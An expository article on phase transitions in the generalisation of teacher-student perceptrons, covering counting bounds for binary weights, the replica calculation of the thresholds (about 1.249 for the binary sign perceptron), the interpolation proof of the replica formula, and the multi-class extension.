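# Phase transitions in the generalisation of single-layer networks, and how a related task shifts them

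## The model: a student network learning from a teacher

A perceptron is the simplest kind of artificial neural network. It multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs a fixed function of the sum, usually its sign, which sorts inputs into two classes. Frank Rosenblatt introduced it around 1960, along with a procedure for adjusting the weights from examples. The aim of this training is generalisation, which means giving correct answers on inputs that were not among the examples.

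The error usually falls gradually as the number of examples grows. In some perceptrons, however, it stays high until the number of examples per weight reaches a critical value, then drops abruptly, in some cases to zero. In the late 1980s, physicists studying these networks recognised this drop as a phase transition, like the freezing of water, and used the mathematics of disordered magnets to calculate where it occurs. Researchers have since proved many of their predictions, studied whether fast algorithms can match the predicted performance, and worked out how the critical values shift when the learner already has information from a related task.

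Engel and Van den Broeck's *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* begins with a perceptron that has 20 inputs and must decide which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. Suitable weights are easy to write down: descending powers of two for the digits of one number, and the same values with a minus sign for the other. The network can also learn good weights from examples. It starts with random weights, which get half the answers right, and a training rule changes them whenever the network misclassifies an example. A few hundred examples are enough to make the error small, even though there are about a million possible inputs.

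### Teacher, student and sample ratio

To get a theory out of such cases, physicists replace the particular rule with a random one. A hidden perceptron, the teacher, has d weights, which form a vector w\*. Nature draws each weight independently from some distribution, the prior. The weights may be binary (+1 or −1 with equal probability), Gaussian, or sparse, with only a fraction κ of them different from zero. The inputs are random too: each of the d components of an input x is independent, with mean zero and variance one. The teacher then labels the input as

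y = φ(w\*·x / √d),

where φ is the output function and the factor √d keeps the weighted sum at a moderate size however many weights there are. In the classic case φ is the sign. Other choices, such as the absolute value, or noise added to the output, give the wider family that statisticians call generalised linear models. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, treat the whole family at once.

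A second perceptron, the student, receives n labelled examples and has to find weights w that reproduce the teacher's answers on new inputs. The theory lets n and d go to infinity together while the sample ratio α = n/d stays fixed. In the limit used in classical statistics, the number of unknowns stays fixed as the data grow, so the unknowns end up known almost exactly. Scaling n with d is right for binary weights because d of them hold d bits and each two-valued label supplies at most one, so no student can identify the teacher from fewer than about d examples.

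In a small network, one training set may be far more informative than another of the same size. As d grows, almost every training set of a given size leads to the same error, a property physicists call self-averaging. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, point out that physicists tend to assume this property and that proving it can be hard.

The model gives the student several advantages that real data sets do not guarantee: a perfect set of weights exists, the inputs have no structure that could mislead the student, and in the basic version the student is given both the prior and the output function. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes such models as idealised but useful, because they show exactly how assumptions built into a learner change the number of examples it needs.

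### From overlap to error

For the sign perceptron one number determines the generalisation error. It is the overlap R, the normalised inner product of the student's and the teacher's weights:

R = w·w\* / (|w| |w\*|).

This is the cosine of the angle θ between the two vectors. To see how it fixes the error, consider the plane that contains both of them. Only the part of an input that lies in this plane affects either weighted sum, and for random inputs in high dimension that part is equally likely to point in any direction. The teacher's label changes sign across the line through the origin perpendicular to w\*, and the student's across the line perpendicular to w. These two lines cross at the same angle θ as the vectors do. Teacher and student therefore disagree in two opposite wedges, each of angle θ, out of a full circle of 2π. The probability of a wrong label is 2θ/2π, or

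ε = arccos(R) / π,

the form in which Kinzel (1997), in *Phase transitions of neural networks*, gives it.

| Overlap R | Share of binary weights with the wrong sign | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

The middle column applies when student and teacher both have binary weights, since R is then one minus twice the fraction of weights with the wrong sign. A student with 95% of its weights right still mislabels one input in seven, because near R = 1 the error shrinks only as the square root of 1 − R.

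### Three kinds of learner

The size R reaches depends on how the student uses the examples. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the examples to give the posterior, a probability distribution over the weight vectors that the teacher might have. When the labels contain no noise, the posterior is the prior restricted to the weight vectors that fit every example.

The Gibbs learner draws one weight vector at random from the posterior and uses it to make predictions. Kinzel describes the version physicists usually study, in which noisy training ends at a weight vector with probability proportional to exp(−βE). Here E is the number of training errors and 1/β acts as a temperature. At temperature zero, only students that fit all the examples remain.

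A Bayes-optimal learner gives each new input the label with the higher total posterior probability across all the students that fit the data. No other learner has a lower expected error. For the sign perceptron, Barbier and colleagues note that a single perceptron whose weights are the posterior averages gives the same labels. Those averages are generally not +1 or −1 even when the teacher's weights are, so the best student of a binary teacher usually has non-binary weights.

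Given the data, the teacher is one more draw from the posterior, and Zdeborová and Krzakala show that in expectation nothing distinguishes it from the other draws. Two Gibbs students therefore overlap with each other as much as either does with the teacher. With weight vectors scaled to squared length d, the Gibbs learner has R = q, where q is this common overlap. Averaging many Gibbs students leaves the inner product with the teacher at qd but shrinks the student's squared length from d to qd, so the Bayes-optimal learner has R = q/√q = √q. At q = 0.81, for example, the Gibbs learner errs on 20% of new inputs and the Bayes-optimal learner on 14%.

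A Gibbs student's error is at most twice that of the Bayes-optimal learner. Suppose that students with a share p of the posterior probability answer +1 to some input. The Bayes-optimal learner is then wrong with probability equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p, while a Gibbs student disagrees with the teacher with probability 2p(1 − p). If one of the two errors goes to zero, so does the other, so both learners have the same critical sample ratio for perfect generalisation.

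Neither is practical, since for binary weights an exact calculation would have to go through 2^d candidates. Most working methods instead minimise a loss, a sum of penalties for fitting the examples badly, often with an extra term that discourages large weights. In logistic regression, an example with label y and weighted sum z adds ln(1 + e^(−yz)) to the loss, and a computer can find the minimum quickly. Barbier and colleagues tested logistic regression with the extra term tuned by hand, and found that its error was very close to optimal when the teacher's weights were sparse Gaussian but well above optimal when they were binary. This is unsurprising, since the loss does not use the fact that binary weights can take only two values.

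### Jumps, gradual change and the need for a large network

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines a learning curve as a plot of the expected error, averaged over training sets, against the number of examples. In the large limit, the natural horizontal axis is α. At a first-order transition, the error jumps from one value to another. At a continuous transition, the error begins to change at a definite α without a jump, typically by falling below the level of random guessing. Many curves have no transition. Barbier and colleagues plot two of these cases for the sign perceptron. With binary weights, the optimal error jumps to zero at α ≈ 1.249, while with sparse Gaussian weights it declines smoothly throughout.

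A jump involves two separate groups of students, one with a poor overlap with the teacher and the other at or near the teacher. As examples accumulate, most of the posterior probability moves from the first group to the second, and a typical student's overlap changes without passing through the values in between. The first group can persist for some time after the second has become more probable, as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Physicists call such a state metastable, and Zdeborová and Krzakala connect it with the difficulty algorithms have near first-order transitions.

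Phase transitions are not perfectly sharp in a network of finite size. Physicists examine the free energy, which is essentially the logarithm of the total probability of the data, divided by d. A first-order transition is a discontinuity in its first derivative, and a continuous transition is usually a discontinuity in its second. For finite d, though, the free energy is the logarithm of a finite sum of exponentials, which is smooth everywhere. A simulation with a few dozen weights therefore shows a steep slope where the theory has a jump, and the slope steepens as d grows. This means a steep drop in a measured learning curve is not enough to establish a phase transition.

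### When are there enough examples?

"Enough" can mean three things, and each has its own threshold.

The weak-recovery threshold α_c is the sample ratio above which a learner can do better than guessing, the weakest standard of success. It may be higher for efficient algorithms than for learners with unlimited computing time. For the sign perceptron, α_c is zero, because multiplying each input by its label and summing the results gives weights with overlap R = 1/√(1 + π/(2α)), which is positive for any positive α. At α = 1, this overlap corresponds to an error of 0.29. The method fails when the label depends only on the absolute value of the weighted sum, because w\* and −w\* then produce identical labels and the contributions cancel. Under such rules, a learner can have a number of examples proportional to d and still do no better than guessing.

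Perfect generalisation is a much stronger requirement. It means that the error tends to zero as d grows, although a vanishing fraction of the weights may still be wrong. The information-theoretic threshold α_IT is the sample ratio above which a learner with unlimited computing time can achieve it. Many perceptrons have no such threshold. Label noise typically rules it out, and so do real-valued weights under the sign rule, because a finite number of yes-or-no answers per weight cannot determine a real number exactly.

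A practitioner also needs an algorithm that finishes in reasonable time. No one knows how to determine what every fast algorithm can do, so theorists usually use approximate message passing (AMP) as the benchmark, because they can calculate its error on random data exactly. The algorithmic threshold α_AMP is the sample ratio above which AMP reaches the optimal error. If α_AMP exceeds α_IT, the range between them is the hard phase, in which the examples contain enough information but AMP cannot extract it. Barbier and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that does better there and tend to think none exists, but that is a conjecture.

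A stricter requirement does not always have a higher threshold. For some symmetric rules, the optimal learner jumps from random guessing to perfect generalisation at α_IT, a sample ratio at which AMP still does no better than chance.

### Where the model came from

Physicists first asked how many random labels a perceptron can store, a problem with no rule to discover. In *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks*, Gardner and Derrida (1989) instead had a second perceptron, the teacher, supply the labels, which gave the first a rule to learn. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) did the same with noisy examples, and found that noise in the training itself can improve generalisation. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* soon afterwards proved rigorously that a transition to perfect generalisation occurs. It credits the discovery of this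 transition in perceptrons with binary weights to Gardner and Derrida (1989), Györgyi (1990), and Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990). The last of these papers, *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, compared two kinds of learning curve. The generalisation error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples when the weights vary continuously and the training error depends smoothly on them, but it can drop to zero in a single jump when the weights are discrete. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) extended the theory to rules that no student of the given design can reproduce exactly.

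## Why the error jumps when weights can take only two values

A perceptron with d binary weights has only 2^d possible settings, so one can count how many still fit the examples at each stage of learning. This count explains why the error jumps and places the critical sample ratio between 1 and about 1.448.

### Counting the students that fit the examples

In a perceptron with 100 binary weights, about 2.4 × 10²³ students have exactly 25 weights wrong. Each has an overlap of R = 0.5 with the teacher and an error of one third, so it agrees with the teacher on a random example with probability two thirds and fits n independent examples with probability (2/3)^n. The expected number of these students that still fit the data is about 600,000 after 100 examples and about 0.001 after 150.

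In a large network, the number of students at overlap R grows as exp(d·s(R)), where

s(R) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Here p = (1 + R)/2 is the fraction of correct weights, and s(R) is its binary entropy in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Each example eliminates a fraction arccos(R)/π of the students at that overlap, on average. After n = αd examples, the expected number of survivors is therefore

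exp(d [s(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)]).

Because d is large, the expected number is exponentially large when the bracket is positive and close to zero when it is negative. The last column of the table gives the sample ratio at which the sign changes.

| Overlap R | Entropy s(R) | Fraction eliminated by each example | α at which the expected number falls below one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
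| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.333 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.423 | 0.253 | 1.448 |
| 0.9 | 0.199 | 0.144 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.031 | 0.045 | 0.68 |

Most students are unrelated to the teacher, but each example eliminates half of these. Students very close to the teacher make few mistakes, but there are few of them. The last students to be eliminated have an overlap of about 0.7 with the teacher, so 15% of their weights are wrong and they mislabel a quarter of new inputs. Once α exceeds about 1.448, the expected number of wrong students is close to zero at every overlap.

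This gives a rigorous upper bound on the threshold, because the probability that any wrong student survives cannot exceed the expected number that survive. Above 1.448, the teacher is almost certainly the only student that fits the data, so any training method that fits every example has found the teacher. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (1996), prove the bound this way for inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction, and credit the number to Gardner and Derrida. For inputs made of +1s and −1s, *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* proved a bound of α = 2.0821. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1992), lowered this to 1.44797. They also showed that the expected number of wrong students grows exponentially with d below that value, so this method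 cannot reduce the bound further.

Grouping students by overlap matters. A simpler bound from learning theory treats every student whose error is above some level as if its error were exactly at that level. For binary weights, this gives an error that falls roughly as (ln 2)/α, with no jump. The smallest possible error of a wrong student is of order 1/√d, so the simpler bound guarantees perfect generalisation only when n is of order d^(3/2), as Haussler and colleagues note. With a million weights, that is a thousand times as many examples as their own bound requires, up to a constant factor.

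### Why one example per weight is not enough

A more careful version of the earlier bit count gives the opposite bound. A given set of n inputs has at most 2^n patterns of labels, and a training method can return only one student for each pattern. It can therefore identify at most 2^n of the 2^d equally likely teachers. When α is below 1, this is a fraction 2^(−(1−α)d), which vanishes as d grows. The result still holds if we accept students with a small fraction of wrong weights. Each student then covers more teachers, but the resulting increase in the exponent goes to zero as the accepted fraction does.

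The threshold must be strictly above 1, because a label carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely given the earlier examples. A student of the sign perceptron does better than guessing at any positive α, so later labels are partly predictable and carry less information. For instance, if the student can already predict the next label with 75% confidence, that label carries only 0.81 bits.

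### Why the average count is too high

Below 1.448 the expected number of wrong students is exponentially large, yet a typical training set may leave none. Suppose, for example, that each new example leaves either 90% or 10% of the remaining students, with equal probability. The average share left is 50%, so out of a million students, about 980 remain on average after ten examples. But a typical run has five examples of each kind and leaves only about six students. One run in 1,024 has ten examples that each leave 90%, so almost 350,000 students remain, and this outcome accounts for about a third of the average.

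Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the same effect in the perceptron. The number of surviving students behaves like a product of many random factors, so its logarithm behaves like a sum and stays close to its average in a large network. The typical number is therefore the exponential of the average logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the typical number cannot exceed the average number.

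Students that share most of their weights give the same answer to most inputs, so they tend to survive together. If a training set leaves one wrong student, it probably leaves many similar ones, while most other training sets of the same size leave none. The bound of 1.448 is therefore too high. The replica method, which averages the logarithm of the number of surviving students, gives a threshold of about 1.25. Haussler and colleagues report that exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights are consistent with this value.

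### The empty region around the teacher

Haussler and colleagues point out that a sudden drop in an upper bound on the error does not prove that the error itself drops suddenly. Better evidence for a jump comes from the students closest to the teacher.

A student with a single wrong weight has an overlap of 1 − 2/d and an error of about 2/(π√d), so over αd examples it makes about 2α√d/π mistakes on average. With 10,000 weights and α = 1, that is about 64 mistakes, and the probability of making none is roughly e^(−64). There are only 10,000 such students, so almost certainly none of them classifies every example correctly.

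The same holds for a range of overlaps near R = 1, where the bracket in the survivor formula is negative. The wrong students that remain lie in a ring around the teacher, with an empty region inside it. For example, at α = 1.2, by the formula, their overlaps lie between about 0.23 and 0.93, which correspond to errors between 43% and 12%. The ring shrinks from both sides as the number of examples grows.

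A typical student therefore cannot approach the teacher gradually. Perfect generalisation is impossible below α = 1, and from α = 1 onwards every wrong student that fits the data has an error of at least about 8%. Once no wrong student fits the data, the error of a typical student must drop from at least about 8% straight to zero.

### Training at high temperature

The argument so far gives only bounds, because it uses the average number of survivors. Seung and colleagues studied noisy training at a high temperature T, a limit in which the average is exact. Each training error then multiplies a student's probability by exp(−1/T), which is only slightly below 1, so learning takes many more examples. In this limit, T and α go to infinity together with α/T fixed.

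With so many examples, the share of them that a student gets wrong is practically equal to its generalisation error, whichever training set it received. Rare training sets then no longer distort the average. The probability that a trained student has overlap R is proportional to

exp(d [s(R) − (α/T) arccos(R)/π]).

The entropy term is largest at R = 0, where most students are, and the error term is smallest at R = 1. Biehl (2021) works through the consequences in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*. Both terms are zero at R = 1. As long as the bracket is positive at some lower overlap, there are so many students there that their combined weight exceeds the teacher's. The typical error falls from 0.5 with no data to 0.39 at α/T = 1 and 0.30 at α/T ≈ 1.7. At that point the bracket is no longer positive anywhere, and the error drops to zero. The threshold is higher than 1.448 because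 this formula uses the error ε, whereas the survivor count used −ln(1 − ε), which is larger.

Poor students persist beyond the transition as a metastable state. Until α/T reaches about 2.08, the bracket still has a local maximum at an overlap well below 1, so a student there is more probable than one slightly better or slightly worse.

At α/T = 1.8, for example, the local maximum is at R ≈ 0.63, an error of 28%. The teacher is far more probable than all the students at this overlap combined. But a training method that changes one weight at a time can reach the teacher only by passing through the overlaps in between. The least probable of these, around 0.95, is about exp(−0.034d) times as probable as the local maximum. For 1,000 weights this factor is about 10^(−15), so training that starts from random weights will in practice stay at the local maximum.

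Kinzel notes that R = 1 is a local optimum at every sample ratio, so a student that matches the teacher exactly can stay there even if examples are later removed. Biehl reports that simulations that varied α during training showed this kind of hysteresis. According to Kinzel, replica calculations show that the transition persists in qualitatively the same form down to zero temperature.

### Why continuous weights give a smooth curve

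If the weights can take any real value, the students cannot be counted, but one can compare volumes. With the length of the weight vector fixed, the students at overlap R form a sphere whose radius is proportional to √(1 − R²). Its volume scales as that radius to the power d, to leading order, so the entropy is

s(R) = ½ ln(1 − R²).

The entropy for continuous weights falls without limit as R approaches 1, whereas the binary entropy falls only to zero. A single binary teacher can outweigh all the other students once their bracket is negative. With continuous weights, the teacher is a point with no volume, so the typical student always stays some distance from it.

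At high temperature, the best compromise between entropy and error has an exact solution. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives

R = (α/T) / √((α/T)² + π²),

and an error of arctan(πT/α)/π. This is 0.40 at α/T = 1 and 0.097 at α/T = 10, and for large samples it approaches T/α. The curve has no jump at any point.

Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, compare the two kinds of weights at zero temperature, using the average survivor count for both. When the error ε is small, the entropy of continuous weights is approximately ln ε, and the examples contribute −αε. The sum ln ε − αε is largest at ε = 1/α. Halving the error lowers the entropy by ln 2, however small the error already is, so each halving takes about twice as many examples.

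For binary weights, the entropy near the teacher is approximately −(π²/2) ε² ln ε. As ε goes to zero, this shrinks faster than αε for any α, so the region around the teacher is empty. The sum can still have a maximum at a larger error, but only while α is small enough. Once that maximum disappears, the typical student can only be at the teacher.

Using the average volume gives the right form for the continuous curve but the wrong constant. The replica method gives an error of about 0.625/α for the Gibbs learner and 0.442/α for the Bayes-optimal learner at large α. With 20 examples per weight, these errors are about 3.1% and 2.2%.

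The two constants differ by a factor of √2 because the Gibbs learner has R = q and the Bayes-optimal learner has R = √q. When q is close to 1, the error is proportional to √(1 − R), and 1 − √q is about half of 1 − q. The perceptron that keeps its decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest example is a practical method that comes fairly close to the optimum, with an error of about 0.50/α.

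### When discrete weights do not give a jump

Discrete weights do not guarantee a jump, because a jump depends on how many students have each level of error. Haussler and colleagues show this with rules that answer yes only if every input on a certain list is 1. Such a rule is a perceptron with weights of 0 or 1 and a suitable cut-off. The student has to find which of N inputs are on the list, where each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

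Suppose first that the correct list is empty, so the right answer is always yes. Any input that is 0 in an example cannot be on the list, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining inputs. None are left after about log₂ N examples, or about 20 for a million inputs. Until shortly before then, some rules that fit the data still answer no to almost everything, so the worst error among them jumps from nearly 1 to zero.

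If the right answer is instead always no, rules with long lists are almost always right, and there are a great many of them. The bound on the error then declines gradually, roughly as (ln λ)/λ, where λ is the number of examples divided by log₂ N. The set of possible students is practically the same in both cases, and only the teacher is different. With weights of +1 and −1, by contrast, every teacher has the same number of students at each overlap and therefore the same learning curve.

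## The replica calculation that predicts the thresholds

Rare training sets inflate the average number of surviving students, so that average can only bound the threshold. The replica method, which physicists devised for disordered magnets, gives the typical number. It applies to any output rule and any prior, and reduces a problem with d unknown weights to a function of two variables.

### From the posterior to copies of the student

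Let P₀ be the prior of a single weight, and let P_out(y | z) be the probability of label y when the weighted sum is z. For a noise-free rule, P_out is 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

P(w | data) = (1/Z) ∏ᵢ P₀(wᵢ) ∏_μ P_out(y_μ | w·x_μ/√d),

where i runs over the d weights and μ over the n examples. The normaliser Z is the sum of these products over all weight vectors, or the integral if the weights are continuous. Zdeborová and Krzakala give its name in statistics, the evidence, since it is the probability of the observed labels under the model. With binary weights and noise-free labels, Z is the number of students that fit every example, divided by 2^d.

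The aim is to calculate the free entropy, (1/d) E ln Z, where E averages over teachers and training sets. Barbier and colleagues note that its negative is the entropy of the labels per weight. Without noise, this entropy is also the information per weight that the labels give about the teacher. A binary teacher holds one bit, or ln 2 nats, per weight, so its free entropy cannot fall below −ln 2.

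The calculation must take the logarithm of the number of surviving students before averaging, because the average number can be much larger than the typical number. In the binary sign perceptron at α = 1, the average grows as exp(0.157d), while the replica calculation gives exp(0.106d) for the typical number. With d = 1,000 weights, these are about 10⁶⁸ and 10⁴⁶.

Averaging a logarithm of a huge sum directly is hard, but averaging a whole-number power of the sum is much easier. The replica method connects the two through the identity

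E ln Z = lim (m → 0) of (1/m) ln E[Z^m].

It holds because Z^m is approximately 1 + m ln Z when m is small. We can check it on the earlier case, in which each new training example leaves either 90% or 10% of the students with equal probability. For one training example, the right-hand side is ln 0.5 at m = 1, ln 0.319 at m = 0.1 and ln 0.302 at m = 0.01. The limit is ln 0.3, which matches the typical share of 30% left per example, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9 × 0.1.

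When m is a whole number, Z^m is a product of m identical sums. It describes m students, the replicas, that receive the same training set and are otherwise independent. Averaging over the labels adds the teacher, which has the same prior and output probabilities as the students. E[Z^m] is therefore a sum over m + 1 weight vectors that all enter in the same way. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (Cornacchia, Mignacco and colleagues, 2022) gives the rest of the calculation in full, for any prior and output rule.

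### Averaging over the inputs

On a single input x, each copy a has a weighted sum w^a·x/√d. If the inputs are Gaussian, the m + 1 sums are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and the covariance between the sums of copies a and b is

Q_ab = w^a·w^b / d.

Once we average over the input and its label, an example's contribution depends on the weights only through Q, the table of overlaps between pairs of copies. Call this contribution J(Q). The n = αd examples are independent, so together they contribute J(Q)^n, or exp(dα ln J(Q)).

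Before the average over the data, each copy of the student depends only on the training set. The average removes the data from the problem but makes the copies depend on one another. Sets of similar copies now have a higher weight, because they are more likely to give the same label to a random input.

The next step is to group the sets of m + 1 weight vectors by their overlaps, just as the survivor count grouped students by their overlap with the teacher. The total prior probability of the sets with a given Q is also exponential in d. To calculate it, physicists write the constraint on each overlap as a Fourier integral, which adds one auxiliary variable per overlap. The sum over weight vectors then splits into d identical sums, one for each position in the vector. The result has the form

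E[Z^m] = ∫ exp(d·H(Q, Q̂)) dQ dQ̂,

where Q̂ stands for the auxiliary variables. Since d multiplies the whole exponent, a stationary point of H determines the integral when d is large. This is the saddle-point method.

### Treating the copies as equivalent

The table Q has m(m + 1)/2 different overlaps between pairs of copies. The identity requires m to go to zero, but a table for a fractional number of copies has no meaning. Physicists avoid this problem by assuming a pattern for the table that makes m an ordinary number in the formulas.

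The simplest pattern is replica symmetry, in which every pair of copies has the same overlap q and every auxiliary variable for a pair has the same value r. The overlap of a copy with itself is 1 if the prior has mean square 1, as it does for binary weights. One can then write the weighted sum of copy a as

√q V + √(1 − q) U_a,

where V and the U_a are independent standard Gaussian variables. All copies share V, while each has its own U_a. This gives each sum a variance of 1 and each pair a covariance of q, as required.

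For a given V, the copies are independent, so each example contributes a single integral over U, raised to the power m + 1, averaged over V and summed over the labels. Since m now appears only in the exponent, it can go to zero, and the terms proportional to m give the free entropy.

The derivation has three gaps. It extends a formula for whole numbers of copies to values of m near zero, it takes d to infinity before taking m to zero, although the identity requires the opposite order, and it assumes replica symmetry. Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, call the method "powerful, if non-rigorous".

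### The formula and its two equations

The result is that the free entropy equals the maximum over q, between 0 and 1, of the minimum over r ≥ 0 of

f(q, r) = ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − rq/2.

The first term depends only on the prior:

ψ(r) = E ln ∫ P₀(w) exp(r w w₀ + √r w G − r w²/2) dw.

Here w₀ is one of the teacher's weights and G is standard Gaussian noise. Up to a constant, this is the free entropy of the much simpler problem of estimating w₀ from the noisy observation √r w₀ + G, where r is the signal-to-noise ratio. In a large network, all the information the examples give about one weight is equivalent to one such observation.

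The second term depends only on the output rule:

Ψ(q) = E ln ∫ P_out(y | √q V + √(1 − q) U) g(U) dU,

where g is the standard Gaussian density. This too comes from a simple problem. The student knows the shared part V of the teacher's weighted sum but not the private part U, and Ψ is the average log-probability that it gives to the correct label. For noise-free labels, −Ψ(q) is the student's remaining uncertainty about the next label. Under the sign rule this uncertainty falls from ln 2 at q = 0 to zero at q = 1.

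The coupling term, −rq/2, links the two simple problems, since the overlap q depends on the quality r of the readings and the quality of the readings depends on q. Setting the derivatives of f to zero gives the two equations

q = 2ψ′(r) and r = 2αΨ′(q).

The first gives the overlap that readings of quality r make possible. The second gives the quality of the readings that α examples per weight provide when the overlap is q. A solution is a pair of values that satisfies both. (Repeatedly substituting one equation into the other also tracks the progress of approximate message passing.)

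For particular priors the first equation is short. Binary weights give q = E tanh(r + √r G), and Gaussian weights give q = r/(1 + r). For the sign rule, the second equation is

r = α/(1 − q) · E[g(u)² / (Φ(u)Φ(−u))], with u = V√(q/(1 − q)),

where Φ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below u. At q = 0 this reduces to r = 2α/π. The first examples therefore already provide some information about each weight, which is why the sign perceptron can beat guessing at any positive α.

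The split into shared and private parts also gives the two generalisation errors. On a new input, the weighted sums of the teacher and a Gibbs student have the same V but different U, so their correlation is q. The Bayes-optimal learner answers with the sign of V, which has correlation √q with the teacher's sum. The earlier formula arccos(R)/π then becomes

ε_Gibbs = arccos(q)/π and ε_Bayes = arccos(√q)/π.

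For real-valued outputs, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average output of all the students in the posterior. Barbier and colleagues note that applying the output function to the average weights instead gives a larger error, although it does not under the sign rule.

### One maximum or two

The formula minimises f over r for each value of q, which leaves a curve in q. The value of q at the curve's highest point is the overlap of a typical student. The two equations can have several solutions, because the curve can have several maxima and minima. Cornacchia and colleagues stress that the Bayes-optimal learner corresponds to the solution with the highest free entropy.

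With Gaussian weights, the prior and coupling terms together equal q/2 + ½ ln(1 − q). Like the entropy of continuous weights, this sum falls to −∞ as q approaches 1. Under the sign rule, the curve has a single maximum, which moves steadily to larger q as the number of examples grows, and the error falls smoothly. For large α, the equations give 1 − q ≈ 1.93/α². Substituting this into the error formulas gives the earlier constants, 0.625 and 0.442.

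With binary weights, the prior and coupling terms instead approach a finite value, −ln 2, at q = 1, the right-hand end of the curve. The output term rises steeply there, by an amount proportional to √(1 − q), so q = 1 is a local maximum at every positive α. This maximum represents the teacher alone, and its height is always −ln 2.

When there are few examples, the curve has a maximum at some q below 1 that is higher than the one at q = 1. This higher maximum represents the many poor students that still fit the data. Each additional example per weight lowers it by −Ψ(q), the uncertainty about the next label. When it falls to the height of the maximum at q = 1, the typical overlap jumps to 1 and the free entropy has a kink, which marks a first-order transition.

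For the binary sign perceptron, Barbier and colleagues find that this happens at α_IT ≈ 1.249. Older papers, and some recent ones such as *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), give 1.245. Barbier and colleagues do not bound the error in their numerical integration, so the third decimal is uncertain.

Solving the two equations at several sample ratios gives the following values.

| α | Overlap q | Gibbs error | Bayes-optimal error | ln(number of fitting students) / d |
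|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| just below α_IT | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| above α_IT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the free entropy plus ln 2. It reaches zero at the threshold, where no poor students remain. Just before the threshold, a typical student still mislabels a quarter of new inputs, and even the best possible predictor mislabels almost a fifth.

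The threshold is also the point at which the labels have supplied one bit for each weight. The first label supplies a full bit, but just below the threshold students can predict labels fairly well, so a new one supplies only about 0.57 bits. The average over the whole training set is 1/1.249, or 0.80 bits per label. This quantifies the earlier argument that one example per weight cannot be enough.

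The poor maximum does not disappear at α_IT. It remains as a metastable state, lower than the perfect one, until α reaches about 1.493.

### How the formula was proved

Physicists used versions of this formula for almost thirty years before anyone proved it in general. Earlier proofs covered only linear outputs with Gaussian noise. Barbier and colleagues gave the general proof in a paper posted in 2017 and published in 2019. They proved that the free entropy converges to the replica-symmetric formula, and that the overlap and the optimal errors follow from the value of q that maximises it.

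Their proof connects the original problem to an easier one without using replicas, through a continuous family of problems with a parameter t that runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the student has the n labelled examples. At t = 1 it has a separate noisy reading of each weight, along with n labels that each depend on a separate hidden number. Each weight and each label then forms its own independent problem, so the free entropies add up to ψ(r) + αΨ(q), apart from constants. For t between 0 and 1, the student receives a mixture of the two kinds of data.

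The last step is to calculate how much the free entropy changes along the way. Its derivative with respect to t has two parts. One produces the coupling term, −rq/2. The other is an unwanted remainder that contains the difference between the actual overlap at t and a freely chosen function q(t). Barbier and colleagues set q(t) to the average overlap at each t, so the remainder vanishes if the overlap hardly fluctuates around its average.

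The average overlap depends on the path taken so far, so this choice makes q(t) the solution of a differential equation. Barbier and colleagues call this adaptive interpolation because the path adapts to the problem, whereas earlier interpolation proofs used a fixed path. Keeping r constant along the path gives a lower bound on the free entropy. Letting r follow the second of the two equations gives an upper bound, by the convexity of ψ and Ψ, and the two bounds coincide.

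The assumptions are mild in most respects:

- The weights are independent draws from a prior with a finite third moment and at least two possible values.
- The entries of the inputs are independent, with mean zero, variance one and a bounded third moment. They need not be Gaussian.
- The output function is continuous almost everywhere, and a moment of the output slightly above the second stays bounded as the network grows.
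- The labels are either discrete or contain some Gaussian noise, however little.

The restrictive assumption is that the student knows the true prior and the true output rule, and Barbier and colleagues state that the formula does not hold without it. The theorem also does not cover exceptional values of α where the highest point is not unique, such as α_IT.

### Three classes

A perceptron can sort inputs into more than two classes if it has one weight vector per class and picks the class with the largest weighted sum. Cornacchia and colleagues applied the replica formula to this case. With three classes, only the differences between the weight vectors affect the label, so a 2 × 2 matrix of overlaps replaces the single number q. An existing interpolation proof for a related two-layer network also covers the Bayes-optimal learner in this case.

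The optimal error comes from solving the equations twice at each sample ratio n/d, where d is the number of inputs, starting once from almost no overlap and once from almost perfect overlap. If the two solutions differ, the one with the higher free entropy gives the optimal error. The teacher has three weights per input. When these weights are Gaussian, the error falls smoothly as n/d increases. When they are binary, the error falls continuously until n/d ≈ 2.45 and then jumps to zero, but the higher-error solution persists as a metastable state until n/d ≈ 2.89.

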